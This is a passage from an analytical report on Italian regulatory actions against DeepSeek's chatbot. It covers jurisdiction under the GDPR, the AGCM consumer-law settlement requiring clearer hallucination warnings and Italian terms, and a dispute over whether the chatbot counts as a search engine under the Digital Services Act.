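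The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete before the Irish authority took over. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It added that the Garante's approach would make competence depend on the nature of the infringement, which an authority should consider only after establishing that it is competent. This reasoning does not apply to a company with no establishment in the EU, because no lead authority can take over the case. In the companion chatbot case, the Garante had based its competence under Article 55 GDPR on the same lack of an EU establishment.

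That would change if DeepSeek opened a European office. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, points out that even a subsidiary set up mainly for structural reasons can shift power to a single authority. If DeepSeek established a subsidiary in Ireland, and the Irish authority recognised it before the Garante finished its investigation, then on the Rome court's reasoning the Garante would have to hand over whatever was still pending, including any decision on a fine. The existing ban might survive, but it is unclear whether an urgent order that the Garante issued before completing its investigation would count as a final decision.

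A remark near the end of the judgment would probably interest DeepSeek's lawyers more. The court cited two rulings by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, and read both as allowing the Garante to impose penalties only if there is a company or "stable organisation" in Italy. DeepSeek has neither, so the remark, taken literally, would mean the Garante could not fine it.

But the argument is weak. The court cited the rulings only as further support, and the case before it was about "cross-border processing", which the GDPR defines as requiring at least one establishment in the Union. The court also accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI before the company had a recognised establishment in the Union, and said that people in the Union must not lose protection because a company is based elsewhere. A general rule that the Garante can act only against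 companies with a presence in Italy would contradict both points.

OpenAI had also argued that the Garante misapplied Article 3(2)(a) and gave inadequate reasons for finding that the GDPR covered ChatGPT from its launch. The court did not rule on that argument because it had annulled the fine on the question of competence. The DeepSeek order also depends on Article 3(2)(a) and has much the same weakness.

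## The competition authority's separate case on hallucination warnings, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, opened a case against DeepSeek under the Consumer Code, separate from the Garante's case on personal data. The AGCM alleged that DeepSeek did not warn people clearly enough about hallucinations, the inaccurate, misleading or invented statements that AI models sometimes produce.

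### How a vague warning could break consumer law

Articles 20 to 22 of the Consumer Code prohibit unfair commercial practices, which include leaving out information that consumers need for a "commercial decision". In the opening notice, printed in its *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025), the AGCM reasoned that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor is such a decision, even though the chatbot is free. It cited Italian court rulings that extend consumer law to free services, including one about the collection of used clothes. The authority argued that people who did not know about hallucinations would choose DeepSeek in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on it, and might then act on its answers about their health, money or legal problems.

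AGCM officials recorded what the site looked like on 11 March 2025. The only notice they found in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which stayed in English even when the conversation was in Italian. The home, registration and login pages carried no warning. DeepSeek admitted in its terms of use that answers might contain errors, but the terms were only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find the link.

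DeepSeek replied that it had already informed its users well enough, citing the notice in the chat window and a similar one that it attached to answers on sensitive subjects. The AGCM had the stronger argument, because "For reference only" does not make clear that an answer may be false, and Italians who read no English cannot understand it.

It is less clear that the vague notice affected anyone's choice. Mistral, a French AI company that faced a parallel case, argued that AI hallucination is common knowledge. If so, a clearer warning might not change which chatbot people choose, especially since competing chatbots hallucinate too. The AGCM did not have to settle this, because it closed both cases without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

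### From the opening notice to the settlement

The AGCM sent DeepSeek the opening notice on 2 April 2025 but received no confirmation of delivery, so it published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June. This is why Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) dates the investigation to June.

On 27 August, DeepSeek asked to see the case file. It offered commitments on 15 September, attended a hearing the next day, and revised its offer on 22 September and 21 November. Commitments are measures that a company proposes and the AGCM makes binding, which closes the case without a finding of infringement. The AGCM accepted DeepSeek's commitments in decision no. 31784 of 16 December and published it on 5 January 2026.

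The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) announced the result of the DeepSeek case on 30 April 2026, along with the results of two similar cases. These concerned Mistral and NOVA AI, a chatbot service run by Scaleup Yazilim. The announcement changed nothing for DeepSeek because its case had ended in December.

### What DeepSeek promised

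| Commitment | Details | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent banner below the chat box | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies", in Italian if the user writes in Italian | Yes |
| Notice on the registration page | Similar wording in Italian, before the button to register | Yes |
| Warning on medical, legal and financial answers | "This answer is generated by AI. Check its accuracy" | Yes, by asking sample questions |
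| Terms of use in Italian | A full translation, shown by default to visitors with an Italian IP address | Yes, from Italy |
| Staff training | Workshops and continuing support on Italian consumer law | No |
| Fewer hallucinations | Technical work during training and use | Barely |

DeepSeek's technical work on hallucinations has three stages. In pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, DeepSeek filters out low-quality data. In post-training, it refines the model with question-and-answer pairs aimed at reducing hallucinations and with a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that training discourages invented ones. Once the chatbot is in use, people can switch on a live web search designed to favour authoritative sources.

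DeepSeek describes much of this as work it had already done in its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form setting out the commitments. The form gives no current hallucination rate, target or test. Researchers could compare older and newer models, but an improvement would not show that the commitment caused it, since DeepSeek has its own reasons to make its models more accurate. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also told the South China Morning Post that the technical improvements were "harder to guarantee" than the interface changes. The Star carried the article as *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*.

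The AGCM (2025) praised these promises in its decision, but the settlement does not depend on them, because the authority considered the clearer warnings and translated terms enough to address its original complaint.

The South China Morning Post also described the result as the first country-specific version of the chatbot, which overstates the change. DeepSeek promised Italian notices and terms, but not a separate model for Italy. The AGCM wrote that the Italian terms would be the site's first national customisation, although DeepSeek had already introduced a Korean privacy policy in spring 2025.

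The other two companies made similar promises about warnings. Mistral had put most of its measures in place before the AGCM's decision of 17 February 2026, and had four more months to translate its whole website. NOVA AI also agreed to explain that it only provides a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. Of the three companies, only DeepSeek promised technical work on hallucinations.

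In November 2026 the AGCM opened another case, against Use AI, a subscription service that gives access to several companies' models, including DeepSeek's. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*, that case concerns hallucination warnings as well as subscription terms and the right to cancel.

### Whether DeepSeek kept its promises

The AGCM's decision set two deadlines for DeepSeek. The company had 90 days from the decision, until 16 March 2026, to carry out its commitments, and 120 days from being notified of the decision to tell the AGCM that it had done so. If the AGCM notified DeepSeek on the day it adopted the decision, the second deadline was 15 April. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, cites the 90-day deadline, while The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* refers to a 120-day compliance window.

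The AGCM did not fine DeepSeek for the old notice. If the company breaks its commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and for repeated breaches the AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days. The authority can also reopen the case if DeepSeek fails to act, if the facts change, or if the decision was based on incomplete or misleading information from the company.

There is no public confirmation that DeepSeek filed its compliance report, but the banner seems to be in place. The South China Morning Post found a longer warning on the Italian-language site in the week the decision was published, and the AGCM wrote on 30 April that permanent disclaimers "have therefore been added". That statement covers all three companies and does not mention any reports, but it suggests that DeepSeek had told the authority something.

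DeepSeek also updated its English terms of use on 27 March 2026. DeepSeek (2026) calls inaccuracy "a common industry-wide issue" and still tells users that answers are "for your reference only". Under the terms, users can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" to stop DeepSeek from using their chats to improve the service. If this setting works in Italy, it fills one of the gaps in the European privacy policy of December 2025, but DeepSeek warns that features may vary between countries.

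### Whether DeepSeek is a search engine

Because DeepSeek's service was online, the AGCM had to ask AGCOM, the communications authority, for an opinion. AGCOM declined in its *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* of 6 November 2025, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so falls under the Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. It relied on a recital of the EU's AI Act, which says that AI systems can be used to provide search engines and gives the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer. AGCOM considered that DeepSeek's search function does this and reserved the right to take its own action.

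The AGCM disagreed and tested the chatbot in December. When asked "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"), DeepSeek answered that it was well and asked how the user was. Google returned results about a song of that name by the singer Dalida. The AGCM added that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user turns the function on, and even then may answer from its training, for example when asked to explain Pythagoras' theorem.

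These tests show that DeepSeek is not always a search engine, but they don't rule out that it sometimes is. Under the recital, an AI system can be an intermediary service or only part of one. The Digital Services Act requires a search engine to be an "intermediary service", a category that covers transmitting, temporarily storing or hosting other people's information. The AGCM also objected that AGCOM had not shown which of these DeepSeek does.

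AGCOM's general approach gained support on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. This status brings extra duties for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users. The designation does not settle DeepSeek's status, but it makes it harder to argue that a chatbot falls outside the act because it also does things other than search.

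The AGCM could keep its case even if it lost this argument. The Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in place, and the Consumer Code gives the AGCM exclusive power over unfair commercial practices, even where the same conduct might also break sector-specific rules. AGCOM wanted to update the two authorities' cooperation agreement to clarify who handles such cases. It does not appear to have opened its own case against DeepSeek.

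### How the settlement fits with the Garante's order

DeepSeek told the Garante that it was not in the Italian market. Less than a year later, it promised the AGCM Italian warnings, Italian terms and staff training in Italian law, all for an unlimited period. Neither the AGCM's decision nor DeepSeek's commitments record any objection to Italian jurisdiction.

In its decision on Mistral, the AGCM (2026) recorded the company's argument that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when Mistral began actively promoting its chatbot in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad. Mistral said that until then Italians could merely access the service, and that the lack of Italian terms showed it was not seeking contracts with them. The AGCM accepted Mistral's commitments without ruling on the point. DeepSeek could have made much the same argument to both the AGCM and the Garante.

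DeepSeek had little reason to contest jurisdiction when it was about to settle with no fine and no finding against it, so its silence on the point is not an admission that it was in the Italian market in January 2025. But the settlement does make it harder for DeepSeek to deny that it offers its service in Italy now. DeepSeek translated its terms into Italian, and under the GDPR, using a member state's language can be evidence of offering a service there. DeepSeek might answer that it translated them only to satisfy a regulator.

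The AGCM had asked DeepSeek whether it had expressly included Italy when it put the app in the stores, and how many Italian users it had had up to 1 March 2025. The answers could have clarified the earlier period. DeepSeek responded in September, but the published decision does not give the number of users or indicate whether the company had selected Italy.

In its commitments, DeepSeek promised to recognise Italian IP addresses so that it could show the right terms. It would need to do the same to block access from Italy, so the promise also casts doubt on its claim to the Garante that such a block was technically impossible.

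Neither the decision nor the commitments mention the Garante's limitation order, which was probably still in force. Yet some of the commitments, such as the Italian notice on the registration page, make sense only if DeepSeek keeps doing what the order forbids.

The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other. The AGCM cannot lift the Garante's order, and accepting commitments about warnings did not give DeepSeek permission to operate. DeepSeek could comply with both by closing the service to people in Italy and keeping the banner for Italian speakers elsewhere. The settlement also made practical sense, because people in Italy were still using the website and were better off with a clear warning. But the AGCM could have stated in its decision that the Garante's order still applied. Someone who read only the decision could easily assume that DeepSeek was free to serve people in Italy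 as long as it displayed the new warnings.
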